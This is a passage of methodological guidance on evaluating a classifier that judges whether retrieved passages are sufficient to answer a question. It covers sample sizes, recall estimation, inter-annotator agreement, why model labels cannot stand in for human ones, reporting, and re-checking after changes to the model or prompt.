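Before asking people to label anything, an operator can run a quick test that Kochergin and Konovalov recommend, pairing each question with passages retrieved for an unrelated one. Almost every "sufficient" label is then a mistake. Qwen3-14B made no such mistakes in 858 cases and phi-4 made 35, but one small model, SmolLM3-3B, labeled 31% of the pairs "sufficient". Passing this test doesn't show that a classifier can handle passages on the right topic.

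The main sample should come from real traffic and include the exact text that the generator received. If the classifier is right about 93% of the time, measuring its accuracy on each label to within five percentage points takes roughly 100 cases of that label. If 10% of contexts are insufficient, a random sample needs about 1,000 cases to include 100 insufficient ones.

Sampling blocked and passed contexts separately takes less work. Suppose the classifier blocked 1,500 of 10,000 questions, and people label 150 blocked and 150 passed contexts. They find 92 insufficient contexts among the blocked ones and one among the passed ones. About 39% of the blocks are therefore wrong. Scaled up, the classifier caught about 920 insufficient contexts and missed about 57, for a recall of 94%. But with only one miss in a sample of 150, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 313, so recall could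 be as low as 75%. An operator who worries most about misses can narrow that range by labeling more of the passed contexts.

At least two people should label each case without seeing the classifier's verdict, the generator's answer or each other's labels. One person's habits can greatly affect the score. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), GPT-5.4 matched two analysts' ratings 80% and 75% of the time, but matched those of a third, stricter analyst only 63% of the time. The models in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) agreed with one annotator in 90–95% of cases and with another in 80–90%, though the annotators had labelled different samples.

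A second model can't replace a second human annotator, because models can agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *NormasTCU* (2026), which collected relevance labels for Brazilian audit rules, kappa was 0.63–0.91 between models but mostly 0.41–0.60 between a model and a person. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over five verdicts from a small model, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model kept making the same mistakes. Model-generated labels also add little to a modest human sample. When von Däniken and colleagues added 5,000 of them to 200 human-annotated cases, their estimate of how often a generator behaved correctly was hardly more accurate.

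The operator should measure how well people agree with each other before scoring the classifier against them. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Judge's Verdict* for models that grade finished answers. Three annotators scored 1,994 answers, and their average kappa of 0.80 became the standard for the models. Joren and colleagues give no such figure when they describe their 115 cases, so it's hard to say how much better than 0.86 a classifier could have done.

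A classifier's agreement with people means less when people often disagree with each other. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026), three experts rated an AI agent's work with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, and adding Google's autorater as a fourth rater gave 0.57. The autorater agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but they often disagreed about what good work is. If the people labelling sufficiency agree this poorly, the operator should rewrite the instructions and have them label a new sample before concluding that the classifier is at fault.

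It also helps to set the required level of agreement in advance. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) required its automatic scorer to reach 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.40 with human annotators. The scorer failed, and the comparison revealed a software fault that had cut off the text in 49 of 50 sampled RAG items. Without the human labels, the fault might have been mistaken for a weakness of the RAG system. After the fault was fixed, the scorer still failed against each annotator.

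The results should include the full table of counts, a separate count of malformed outputs, and, for each label, the share of cases the classifier got right, with an interval. If the software silently treats malformed outputs as "sufficient", the score partly measures that rule.

Cases on which people disagreed belong in a separate table. A majority vote would treat the more common view of how much a reader may infer as correct, and would count the classifier as wrong when its label matches that of a careful minority. The classifier's labels on these cases are still worth reporting because they show whether it tends to allow or block an answer when people disagree.

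Any change to the prompt, labels, model, search method or documents calls for a new check. Rerunning the old cases and comparing the results case by case shows whether the classifier's labels have changed, while a fresh sample shows whether the questions and contexts have changed. Both checks are worth repeating occasionally even when nothing seems to have changed, because the developer of a hosted model can update it without notice. Mohammadi found that one test case gave the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite answer in all three runs six days later, with the model's randomness set to zero.
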